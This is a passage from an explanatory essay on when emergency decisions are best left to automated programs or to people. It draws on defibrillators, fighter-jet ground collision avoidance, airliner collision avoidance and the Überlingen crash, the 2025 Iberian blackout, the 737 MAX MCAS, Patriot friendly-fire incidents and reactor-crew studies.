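If a supervisor lacks the time or information to form a judgement, as when Patriot missile crews had only a few seconds to veto a launch, it is better to remove the role than to pretend that it is a safeguard. No experiment has settled this, but a nominal supervisor catches few errors, and their presence can persuade managers that they don't need other protection. The supervisor may also take the blame for a decision they could not have changed. Removing the role forces designers to put the protection somewhere else, such as in an independent automatic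 limit. People can still keep the power to shut the program down, as the controllers of Deep Space 1 did, without approving each action.

Bainbridge accepted this for failures that unfold within seconds and without warning. These need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She concluded that nobody should build the plant if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

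## How have programs that act alone in emergencies performed?

Public defibrillators, software that pulls fighter jets out of dives, and the system that stops airliners colliding all have long records of responding automatically to failures that unfold within seconds. Specialists' knowledge of when to act is built into all three, although none is a textbook expert system with a separate inference engine. In each case the program decides what to do, but a person may still have to press a button or move the controls.

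### Defibrillators

In ventricular fibrillation, the lower chambers of the heart quiver instead of pumping. An electric shock can restore a working rhythm, but the patient's chances of survival fall with every minute of delay. An automated external defibrillator (AED) lets a bystander give the shock. It measures the heart's electrical signal through two sticky pads on the chest. A shock doesn't help a heart with no electrical activity and can disrupt a normal rhythm, so the device must check whether a shock can treat the patient's rhythm.

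Philips (2017) divides its defibrillators' analysis into three parts. One checks that the pads have good contact with the skin, another looks for artefacts (disturbances in the signal from sources such as movement), and the last classifies the heart rhythm and decides whether to shock. In one ZOLL device, the analysis takes about nine seconds, according to the company's *ECG Analysis Algorithm Accuracy*.

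Sensitivity is the share of shockable rhythms that a defibrillator recognises, and specificity is the share of other rhythms that it does not shock. The American Heart Association published minimum goals for both in 1997, and manuals from Philips and SHOOKA list these goals alongside their own test results.

| Rhythm | Correct decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse (strong) ventricular fibrillation | Shock | Over 90% |
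| Rapid ventricular tachycardia (a dangerously fast rhythm) | Shock | Over 75% |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | Over 99% |
| No electrical activity | No shock | Over 95% |
| Other rhythms that a shock won't help | No shock | Over 95% |

The goals are stricter about needless shocks than about missed ones, even though untreated fibrillation is fatal and would normally justify a low threshold for shocking. One reason is that the device analyses the rhythm again a couple of minutes later, so a miss often only delays treatment. Another is that bystanders may put the pads on someone who has only fainted.

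Manufacturers run these tests on stored recordings, which in Philips's case come from its own database. The devices have performed less well in actual emergencies. *Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* covers cardiac arrests in Boston from 1995 to 1997, for which a paramedic and a physician independently reviewed the rhythms stored in the devices. Sensitivity was 81.0% and specificity 99.9%, according to American Academy of Family Physicians' *Tips from Other Journals*. Part of the shortfall in sensitivity came from fine fibrillation, a weaker signal that the 90% goal doesn't cover. Operators caused slightly more than half of the 132 errors in 3,448 uses, typically because someone moved or ventilated the patient while the device was analysing the heart rhythm.

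On most public defibrillator models, a bystander has to press a button to deliver the shock. They can refuse, and should if someone is touching the patient, but they can't order a shock that the device hasn't advised. Leaving the safety check to the bystander and the diagnosis to the program seems sensible, since a bystander can see whether anyone is touching the patient but can't read a heart rhythm.

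The best evidence that automated defibrillators save lives comes from a randomised trial, reported in *Public-Access Defibrillation and Survival After Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2004). Researchers recruited more than 19,000 volunteers at 993 sites in North America, such as shopping centres and apartment blocks. Volunteers at some sites learned only cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), while those at others also had defibrillators. At the sites with defibrillators, 30 of 128 patients survived to leave hospital, compared with 15 of 107 at the sites with CPR alone. The devices gave no inappropriate shocks.

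Hallstrom and the other investigators reported a relative risk of 2.0, which reflects twice as many survivors. The survival rate per arrest rose less, from 14% to 23%. The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk is 1.07 to 3.77, so the true benefit could be anywhere from a slight increase in survivors to nearly four times as many.

Almost all of the benefit came from public places, where there were 29 survivors with defibrillators and 14 without. The American College of Cardiology's *Public Access Defibrillation Trial* (2010) reports one survivor in each group in residential buildings. A 2008 trial of home defibrillators among about 7,000 heart attack survivors found almost the same death rate with and without one. The device analyses heart rhythm the same way in a flat as in an airport, but at home there is often nobody awake and nearby to fetch it.

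In a North American registry of nearly 14,000 cardiac arrests between 2005 and 2007, 24% of patients survived if a bystander had applied an automated defibrillator, compared with 9% of those who received only bystander CPR. Bystanders had applied a defibrillator in only about 2% of the arrests. The patients were not randomly assigned, and people who collapse in front of witnesses in a public place are more likely to survive anyway.

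These studies compared a shock from a volunteer with waiting for the ambulance, which is the right comparison when no cardiologist is present. None of them compared the device's judgement with a cardiologist's.

### Pulling a fighter jet out of a dive

A fighter pilot can lose track of which way is up, get absorbed in another task, or pass out in a tight turn as blood drains from the brain. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* states that 75% of F-16 pilot deaths happen when a working aircraft crashes into the ground. In 2014 the US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which Lockheed developed with NASA and the Air Force's laboratory.

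The program needs no extra sensors. It takes the aircraft's position and motion from the navigation system and compares them with a digital map of the terrain. According to a NASA briefing, it repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take during an emergency recovery. When that path is about to touch a safety margin above the ground, the program takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, or five times the force of gravity.

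In a simplified example, a jet is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second, losing 125 metres of height every second. At constant speed, a 5g pull-up takes about 210 metres of height. If rolling level takes one second (125 metres) and the safety margin is 50 metres, the program must act at 385 metres, about three seconds before impact. A system that first gave the pilot five seconds to answer a warning would have to sound it 625 metres higher, at about 1,010 metres, where a pilot practising an attack may be diving on purpose.

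Waiting also improves the evidence. At 1,010 metres, a steep dive is weak evidence that the pilot is in trouble. A pilot who knows where the ground is will nearly always have pulled up before 385 metres, so if the jet is still diving at that height, the pilot probably can't or won't respond in time. But waiting leaves almost no room for error in the map or the prediction.

The developers ranked avoiding harm and not impeding the pilot above preventing collisions. Air Combat Command says the system must therefore activate only when necessary to prevent a crash. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that engineers also adjusted the predictions and height margins to reduce needless interventions. One series of flight tests included about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The pilot can override the system but doesn't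 have to approve a recovery, because an unconscious pilot couldn't do so.

The latest count, from Lockheed, is 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved by automatic ground collision avoidance, as JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because it is older. Both organisations helped build the system, and their counts assume that the aircraft would have crashed without it.

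That is a matter of judgement, as three incidents in another fighter, the F-22, illustrate. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, the Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed counts only one. In the one they agree on, in June 2020, a disoriented pilot had rolled the aircraft partly upside down and was descending at about 600 miles an hour. The software recovered it about 2,600 feet above the ground. In a 2016 incident that they disagree on, the pilot heard the system's warning and recovered without its help. (The F-22 version is closer to a protection system, because it uses a fixed minimum height that the pilot sets.)

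The most convincing cases are those in which the pilot was unconscious. Popular Science also reported two such incidents over Nevada in 2020, in which the software took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped to complete it, but it is unlikely that both would have woken in time without the software.

The Air Force's laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. A dozen saves can't confirm that figure, because they leave out the crashes that the system failed to prevent and the times it intervened needlessly. Comparing crash rates in F-16s with and without the software would provide much stronger evidence. Still, the US Navy plans to install the system on two of its aircraft types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

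### Orders to climb or descend

All large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft and calculates their distance from the time each reply takes. Each reply also contains the other aircraft's altitude. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how TCAS chooses which order to give the pilot.

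1. It extends both flight paths in straight lines and estimates when the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be.
2. If both numbers are small, it models a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to respond.
3. It picks the direction that gives more separation.
4. It then picks the gentlest rate of climb or descent that gives enough.

For example, two aircraft at the same height, six nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, will meet in 24 seconds. Suppose one pilot follows a TCAS instruction to climb at 1,500 feet a minute (25 feet a second). After the five-second delay and about three seconds to reach that rate, that aircraft will have gained about 435 feet when the two pass. They will be about 870 feet apart if the other aircraft descends in the same way, but still at the same height if it climbs instead.

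The two programs therefore coordinate. The first to choose a climb sends the other aircraft a message not to climb. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the program on the aircraft with the higher identification number reverses its order.

TCAS, the collision avoidance system used on aircraft, is strictly an advisory system because it normally leaves the flying to the pilots. It was less clear how far pilots could overrule it until the question was settled after a collision.

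### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the aircraft's automatic collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the 757's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided, and all 71 people on board died.

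The controller could not see TCAS's instruction. The Tupolev's crew had to choose between that instruction and the controller's, and the German investigators later found that the international and airline rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. A similar conflict had almost caused two Japanese airliners to collide seventeen months earlier.

TCAS also had a fault. Kochenderfer and colleagues point out that the aircraft would have missed each other if the program had detected that the Tupolev was descending and told the 757 to climb. Its logic did not allow it to reverse its instructions in this situation, and engineers later added that ability.

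The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation rules, changed its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a TCAS order even if it contradicts a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Controllers must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the risk of collision has passed.

This rule gives the program more authority than the human expert, the reverse of the usual default, for reasons fairly specific to this task. TCAS measures the other aircraft directly, updates every second, and has already coordinated the manoeuvre with the other aircraft. A crew that obeys the controller breaks that coordination, even if the controller's instruction would have worked had both crews followed it. The exception for danger lets a pilot disregard TCAS on seeing, for instance, that the aircraft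 is about to stall.

Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, put the rate of mid-air collisions at one in every 100 million hours of jet transport flight, about a tenth of the rate in 1970. Air traffic control also improved during those years, so the drop doesn't show how much TCAS contributed. Because collisions are so rare, researchers estimate the effect of TCAS by simulating encounters with and without it. The data behind such simulations grew from 1,683 recorded encounters to 427,367 (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008).

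### From rules to a table of costs

TCAS resembles an expert system because specialists wrote and adjusted its large collection of rules over decades. Kochenderfer (2010) notes that nobody could still justify some of these rules. An engineer who doesn't know why a rule exists can't safely remove it. The rules also produced many needless alerts. In some situations, more than 80% of alerts came during normal procedures with no risk of collision.

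The FAA had MIT's Lincoln Laboratory develop a replacement, ACAS X. Its engineers wrote a probability model rather than rules for when to alert. The model gives the probability of each position the aircraft might reach next, including the chance that pilots respond late or not at all. The engineers also assigned a large penalty to a near collision and small penalties to giving an order, reversing it or making it steeper. A computer then finds the action with the lowest expected penalty in each of up to 10 million situations and stores the answers in a table.

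The calculation starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards. Suppose it assigns a penalty of 1,000 to a near collision and 10 to an order. At the last moment when an order can help, the aircraft may be in one of two positions.

| Position | Near-collision risk if silent | Risk after an order | Cost of silence | Cost of an order | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.1% | 10 | 10 + 1 = 11 | Stay silent |
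| B | 5% | 0.5% | 50 | 10 + 5 = 15 | Give the order |

One second earlier, the aircraft is equally likely to reach A or B. If the program waits and then makes the better choice, the expected penalty is the average of 10 and 15, or 12.5. If an immediate order would leave a risk of 0.3%, its penalty would be 10 + 3 = 13, so the program should wait. A rule that compared acting now only with never acting, which has a penalty of 30, would give the order too early. The table avoids this by including the value of waiting for another reading.

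The real table contains such delays when two aircraft are at nearly the same height, because a second or two may reveal which one will end up higher. The delays surprised people who had worked for years on TCAS, which has no equivalent. The full calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer of the time, and the table filled about 300 megabytes. In flight, the program estimates the situation and looks up the best action once a second.

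In simulations, ACAS X reduced the risk of collision by 47% compared with TCAS and gave 40% fewer alerts overall. For every 100 near collisions that would have happened without any system, about 9 remained with TCAS and about 5 with ACAS X. (Kochenderfer and colleagues also describe this as a 54% improvement in safety, but 54% is roughly the share of the risk that remained.) The laboratory that designed ACAS X produced these figures before the system's first planned flight test, so they don't show how it performed in use, although the tests included more than 100,000 real encounters from radar recordings.

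ACAS X did worse on approaches to parallel runways, where it gave 2,783 more alerts than TCAS, an increase of over a third. The engineers had left these approaches out of the model because they are rarely dangerous. The program therefore treated an aircraft on the next runway like any other aircraft flying close by. A later version tuned for parallel runways outperformed TCAS there in simulations.

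Specialists still shaped the design by reviewing six rounds of results and asking for changes. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes further tuning of the penalties to make the orders acceptable to pilots. This is probably a better use of specialists than asking them for thousands of rules, since they can debate whether the penalty for a needless order is too high without working out what the program should do in each of 10 million situations.

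### Why these tasks suit a program

The defibrillator only has to determine whether a shock will help a heart rhythm, Auto GCAS whether an aircraft can still clear the ground, and TCAS whether two aircraft are about to collide. None has to identify why the heart failed or why the pilot stopped responding. The failing pump was harder because the right remedy depended on the cause.

They also have a safe action that specialists agreed on in advance, and taking it needlessly usually does little harm. An unnecessary climb of a few hundred feet is a nuisance, and an unnecessary pull-up spoils a training run. When a needless action does so little harm, the earlier test for delegation favours the program even if the action is rarely needed. An unnecessary shock to a healthy person would do far more harm, which is why the specificity goals for defibrillators are so high.

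Designers also had plenty of cases to learn from. Heart rhythms and aircraft encounters are common enough to record by the thousand. Auto GCAS has rarely had to act in a real emergency, but engineers could test it repeatedly in deliberate dives because the physics of recovery is the same as in an accidental dive, whereas they cannot melt a reactor core repeatedly to test a program.

These are success stories, however, and programs that did badly in similar roles are less likely to have stayed in service long enough to build such a record. They also all depend on direct, correct measurements. A program with a narrow question and a standard action can still cause a disaster if its sensor is wrong, as MCAS did on the Boeing 737 MAX.

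## When do encoded rules make an emergency worse?

Suppose a switch stops the failing pump whenever its outlet pressure falls below 4 bar. Even a rule this simple can do harm in four ways.

- **False input:** the gauge is broken, and the switch stops a healthy pump.
- **Wrong threshold:** the pump could have run safely at 3 bar.
- **Outside the scope:** the pump is feeding fire hoses, and losing the water is worse than wrecking the pump.
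- **Sound rules that do harm together:** ten pumps with identical switches feed one pipe. When one stops, the pressure falls for the other nine, so switches that each protect a pump can together cut off the water.

All but the first of these contributed to the collapse of the Spanish and Portuguese power grids on 28 April 2025, which cut off more than 50 million people. People also clearly acted too slowly, so the collapse supports both sides of the argument about delegation. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel's briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), attributes the blackout to a combination of factors and describes it as the first of its kind in Europe, in that the voltage was too high.

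### Reactive power and voltage

In an alternating-current grid, some energy only moves back and forth between power stations and the electric and magnetic fields around lines and machines. Engineers call this reactive power and measure it in Mvar to distinguish it from active power, which runs motors and heaters and is measured in MW. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage.

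A power line both produces and absorbs reactive power. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, explains that the amount it produces is nearly constant, while the amount it absorbs depends on the square of the current. Lightly loaded lines therefore produce more than they absorb, which raises the voltage. For example, if a line produces 50 Mvar and absorbs 50 Mvar at its usual current, halving the current cuts the amount absorbed to a quarter, or 12.5 Mvar, and leaves a surplus of 37.5 Mvar.

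Operators can lower a grid's voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. Conventional power stations can also adjust how much they absorb as the voltage changes. Spain's wind and solar plants instead kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their active power. A solar plant that absorbed 20 Mvar while generating 100 MW would absorb 10 Mvar at 50 MW and none after disconnecting, however high the voltage was. On the day of Spain's blackout, only ten conventional plants were controlling the voltage continuously. Few of them were in the south, where much of the solar power was, and a distant plant has little effect on local voltage.

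### A protocol with a side effect

At 12:03 on 28 April 2025, power and voltage in Spain and Portugal began to swing up and down about once every 1.6 seconds. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, traced the swings to a solar plant in the province of Badajoz and suspected a fault in its controls (*Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025*, 2025). A slower swing across the whole European grid followed at 12:19.

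Control-room staff followed a protocol agreed with France. They reconnected power lines and cut exports, which damped the swings. The swings had pulled the voltage down, so staff also disconnected some shunt reactors. But the protocol helped to create a new problem, because spreading less power over more lines reduced the current in each line and raised the voltage.

The operators noticed the voltage problem and began connecting reactors again from 12:22. They also asked for a gas-fired plant in Andalusia to start up and help control the voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to start.

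EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by an American electricity research institute, counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage control on the morning of the incident. Control rooms commonly use programs that simulate what would happen if a line or plant failed, but these may run only every five or ten minutes, so several quick switching actions can leave the grid in a state that no simulation has checked. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review, and both benefit if attention falls on the grid operator. The point about simulations is still reasonable, although EPRI could not establish which tools the Spanish control room had.

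### The last 90 seconds

At 12:32:00 the voltage on the 400 kV network was below 420 kV, within its limits. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes the panel's findings on the next minute and a half.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Smaller wind and solar units cut or lost another 208 MW, and net demand on local networks rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels disconnected. |
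| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, and the grid lost 355 MW of generation. |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnected, with a loss of 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected, with a loss of 928 MW. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic systems started to disconnect customers. |
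| 12:33:20 to 12:33:21 | The alternating-current links to Morocco and France disconnected. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnected, and the grid collapsed. |

The three large losses add up to 2,010 MW. The continental grid keeps enough reserve to replace a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, so the missing power alone should not have caused a blackout. The more serious problem was that these plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each time some disconnected, the voltage rose for those that remained.

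### Too slow by hand

At 12:32, Spain had connected only about 58% of its shunt-reactor capacity. Someone had to decide to connect each remaining reactor and then switch it in. The operators had 76 seconds between the start of the rapid voltage rise and the loss of the Badajoz plants, and 19 seconds between the Granada and Badajoz losses. On the nuclear handbook's curve, a crew has no chance of a correct diagnosis within one minute. These operators already knew that the voltage was rising, so they had less to diagnose, but they still had to choose which reactors to connect.

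The case for delegation is strong here because a reactor connected unnecessarily does little harm if the program can soon disconnect it. The earlier test therefore favours automation even if such emergencies are rare. The technology already existed, and EPRI reports that France's grid operator switches about half of its comparable equipment automatically. In Sweden in 2022, a fault lasted seven seconds, and 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession. The voltage briefly went too low and too high, but the switching helped prevent a collapse.

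The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the Spanish cascade. Switching reactors on automatically would have made some of the idle reserves available in time, if the reactors were in the right places. This would hardly have required an expert system, since a simple rule with a voltage limit and a short delay could handle most of the switching.

### Too quick to disconnect

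Other automatic equipment acted too readily. Overvoltage protection disconnects a power plant before high voltage can damage it. Spain allowed temporary grid voltages of up to 435 kV, above the usual European limit of 420 kV, but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. This left almost no margin, and the grid could run within the rules at a voltage where some plants were allowed to disconnect.

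Some plants disconnected even earlier. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that at least ten disconnections broke the requirements. The panel found that some thresholds were set below the required voltage and that some protection acted instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Some equipment also measured the voltage away from the point where the plant joined the grid, according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026).

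The Granada transformer shows why it matters where voltage is measured. It connected several plants at 220 kV to the 400 kV network, and its protection responded to high voltage on the 220 kV side. At that moment the 400 kV side was at only 417.9 kV, Modern Power Systems reports. Between 11:04 and 11:09 that morning, two railway transformers in the province of Zaragoza had already disconnected while the transmission voltage was within range. Red Eléctrica later described this as a prelude to what may have happened elsewhere, and inferred that the owner had not adjusted the transformers quickly enough.

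An owner can have good reasons to set a low threshold, because disconnecting needlessly loses them some sales, while staying connected at a high voltage may destroy expensive equipment. Almost all the harm from a blackout falls on other people, so an owner who considers only their own losses will choose a lower voltage than is best for the country. Perhaps no one in Spain chose a setting this way, but the incentive is a reason not to leave the choice entirely to owners.

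Nobody can say how much of the collapse came from bad settings, because the panel could not establish the cause of most of the disconnections. The parties also have reasons to blame one another. Sara Aagesen, Spain's energy minister, said some plants had disconnected "without technical justification", according to Strategic Energy. Red Eléctrica says it did not fail. In April 2026 Spain's competition regulator opened proceedings against both Red Eléctrica and power companies.

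### Sound rules that do harm together

Correct settings might not have been enough. For example, five plants might be set to disconnect at 433, 434, 435, 436 and 437 kV, on a grid where the voltage has just reached 433 kV. If each disconnection raises the voltage by 0.8 kV, the first plant disconnects and the voltage settles at 433.8 kV, so the other four stay connected. If each raises it by 1.2 kV, the first disconnection takes the voltage to 434.2 kV, which disconnects the second plant. That raises the voltage to 435.4 kV, and the remaining plants disconnect in turn.

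The thresholds are the same in both cases, but the outcome depends on whether one disconnection raises the voltage past the next threshold. An engineer who inspected each plant separately would find five reasonable rules and no sign of the danger, because finding it requires studying the whole grid. The 2025 paper *The Iberian Blackout* does this in simplified form, reproducing the cascade on a standard 39-node test grid. This supports the explanation but can't confirm exactly what happened in Spain.

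Automation that only some operators have could create another interaction of this kind. RAND, an American research organisation, has simulated grids where only some operators use AI. Differences in speed could cause problems in such grids. Suppose that two neighbouring regions both see the voltage rise. A program in one region connects a reactor within a second. In the other, a crew has already begun connecting a reactor and finishes three minutes later. Either reactor alone would have corrected the voltage, but together they lower it too far. To prevent this, the crew needs to see what the program has done and be able to cancel its own action, or the two regions need to agree in advance on who acts first.

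### A defence plan for a different emergency

When demand exceeds generation, the frequency of the alternating current falls. Grids therefore have automatic systems that disconnect blocks of customers at set frequencies to restore the balance. The systems in Spain and Portugal started at 12:33:19, and the panel confirmed that they worked as required. But their designers had planned mainly for a shortage of generation, whereas high voltage caused this shortage.

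Disconnecting customers made the voltage problem worse. Bialek explains that it removed equipment that absorbed reactive power and left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. The cascade was already well under way, so it would be too strong to say that the defence plan caused the blackout. The frequency was also falling, so disconnecting customers was correct by the only measurement the rule used.

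Other rules were also written for slower events. In Spain, the voltage was more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds, according to a passage from the panel's report reprinted in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). The European scale for classifying grid incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after more than 30 seconds, so Spain had no overvoltage violation under that scale, even though overvoltage brought down its grid that day.

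### What the panel recommended

The panel wants more automation in some places and less sensitive automation in others. It recommends that grid operators connect shunt reactors automatically and that generators, where possible, respond to the voltage itself instead of keeping a fixed ratio. It also recommends that Spain apply the usual European limit of 420 kV, which would restore a margin below the voltages at which plants disconnect.

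The panel recommends that grid operators check the protection thresholds and minimum delays of generators and of the transformers and lines that connect them. A plant that can withstand 440 kV is little help if its transformer disconnects first. Operators should also investigate every unexpected disconnection in normal service. This seems especially valuable because they could use small events like the one in Zaragoza to test settings that otherwise matter only in a crisis. New small solar units should be able to stay connected through short periods of high voltage.

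The panel also wants defence plans to detect rapid voltage changes and to avoid disconnecting neighbourhoods whose solar panels are supplying the grid. All these recommendations are voluntary. They also matter outside Spain, because Balkan Green Energy News reports that another ENTSO-E investigation found that overvoltage caused a blackout in North Macedonia.

### One faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

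The Spanish protection mostly acted on voltages that really were high somewhere, but a program called MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX acted on a danger that did not exist. Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when its nose was too high. If the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too large during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

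On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain used switches on the control column to bring it back up. Because the false reading persisted, MCAS could act again five seconds after he released the switches. This cycle repeated more than twenty times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who corrected less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and another 157 people died.

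Comparing the two sensors would have revealed the disagreement. It would not have identified the faulty one, but MCAS could have stayed inactive without that information, because doing nothing was much safer than pushing down the nose of an aircraft in normal flight. Letting MCAS activate repeatedly was a separate mistake. Twenty nose-up corrections by a pilot are strong evidence that the program is wrong, but the design treated every activation as a new event and ignored the pilot's corrections.

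Boeing had relied on the pilots as a safeguard, assuming in its safety analysis that they would recognise the unwanted movement and respond within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had not included the other warnings a failed sensor would set off. The Lion Air pilots faced those warnings without knowing that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

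The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric motor that moved the tail and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also switched it off, but their aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. An off switch can save an aircraft, but only if the crew uses it early enough and can manage without the other functions it disables.

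The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree too much. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too large, and the pilots can always overcome its effect by pulling back on the control column.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer classifies objects on its radar and can launch missiles automatically. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

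The British inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad because they covered missiles from around the world instead of the threat expected from Iraq. The Tornado also did not reply to the signal used to identify aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had little practice at spotting false alarms. The inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change.

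On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the computer had reported a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how the crew was told to make the launchers ready, without an order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. (In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that appeared to be targeting him. Nobody was hurt.)

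A very small error rate was enough to cause these deaths. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the coalition had flown about 41,000 sorties, giving Patriot units many millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. If there were 10 million such chances and the computer was wrong once in 5 million, it would produce two false targets. Patriots engaged only nine real ballistic missiles during the war, so two of the eleven engagements, or 18%, would be mistakes. A crew that trusts the computer because it is almost always right about aircraft will greatly overestimate how often it is right when it reports a missile.

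The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, but more control helps only if operators also have evidence that doesn't come from the computer's classification. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had poor communications with other units, and they might have learned little from watching the same symbol for another minute, except that its path was changing. Waiting was also dangerous, since a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them.

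### Do people do better once the rules run out?

The usual answer to these failures is for a person to take over when a situation falls outside the rules. In an international study of methods for predicting human error, the Halden laboratory tested something close to this by giving reactor crews accidents in which the written procedures fitted badly or the instruments were wrong.

In one accident, a broken tube in a steam generator leaked radioactive water from the reactor's cooling circuit. Crews had to identify and isolate the damaged steam generator. In the basic version, radiation readings pointed clearly to a broken tube, and 13 of 14 crews finished within the allowed 20 minutes. In the complex version, a broken steam pipe masked the problem and the usual radiation readings were missing. The procedure relied heavily on those readings, so the crews had to notice that the water level in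 one steam generator was unusually high and work out why. Only 7 of the 14 crews finished within the allowed 25 minutes. The other 7 took longer, most by only a few minutes.

Every crew eventually found the broken tube, whereas a program with only the procedure's rules might never have found it. But a builder who had thought of this accident could have added a rule about the water level, and the program would have applied it at once. The crews' advantage was in handling a case that the procedure did not cover well.

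People did worse when the instruments were wrong. In another Halden accident, the steam generators lost their water supply, and the procedure required crews to start an emergency cooling method once the water levels fell far enough. Two of the level gauges were stuck too high, so the levels never appeared to fall that far. Seven of the ten crews started the cooling too late. They were highly trained and had other readings that could have exposed the fault, but most waited for the gauges to reach the level specified in the procedure, much as a simple program would have.

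The Halden samples are small, and the researchers designed the accidents to be unusually difficult. Still, neither these results nor the Leeds doctors' results on conditions missing from the program's list give much reason to think that a person will reliably succeed where the rules fail. People sometimes find an answer that nobody wrote down, but they need time and at least one trustworthy source of information.

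Spain's grid operators had useful information and a sensible plan, but the gas plant they had asked for was more than an hour from starting when the grid collapsed. Automatic reactors might have held the voltage down long enough for the plan to work, although they would not have revealed why it was rising.

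## Can a program restart a power plant or a blacked-out grid?

Programs start individual power plants every day, but people still restore a blacked-out grid, largely with a written plan and a telephone. Researchers have been designing expert systems for grid restoration since at least 1983. The task looks suitable for such systems because the steps follow known physics and few operators ever get to learn from a full blackout.

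### Starting one plant

A power plant uses electricity before it produces any, because its pumps, fans and controls have to run first. Gas turbines typically start this way.

1. Pumps send oil to the bearings. The shaft stays still until the oil pressure is normal.
2. A motor spins the turbine, and air blows out any leftover gas. The fuel valves stay shut until this has gone on long enough.
3. An igniter lights the fuel. If the detectors register no flame within seconds, the valves close again.
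4. The turbine accelerates to its working speed. Strong vibration or a very hot exhaust stops the start.
5. A synchroniser matches the generator's voltage, frequency and timing to the grid's, then closes the breaker that connects them.
6. The plant raises its output, no faster than its metal parts can safely heat up.

Modern turbines generally run through the whole start-up sequence after a single command, so leaving this task to a program is routine. People step in when the program stops at an unmet permissive, a condition that must hold before the next step. If the detectors register no flame, the fuel may have failed to light or the detectors may be dirty. Overriding the detectors gets the plant running if they are dirty, but may fill a hot turbine with unburned gas if they are working.

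Large steam plants follow a similar pattern much more slowly, because uneven heating can crack thick metal. Some can restart quickly only while still hot, so a short delay early on can lead to a long one.

### Xenon and the restart window

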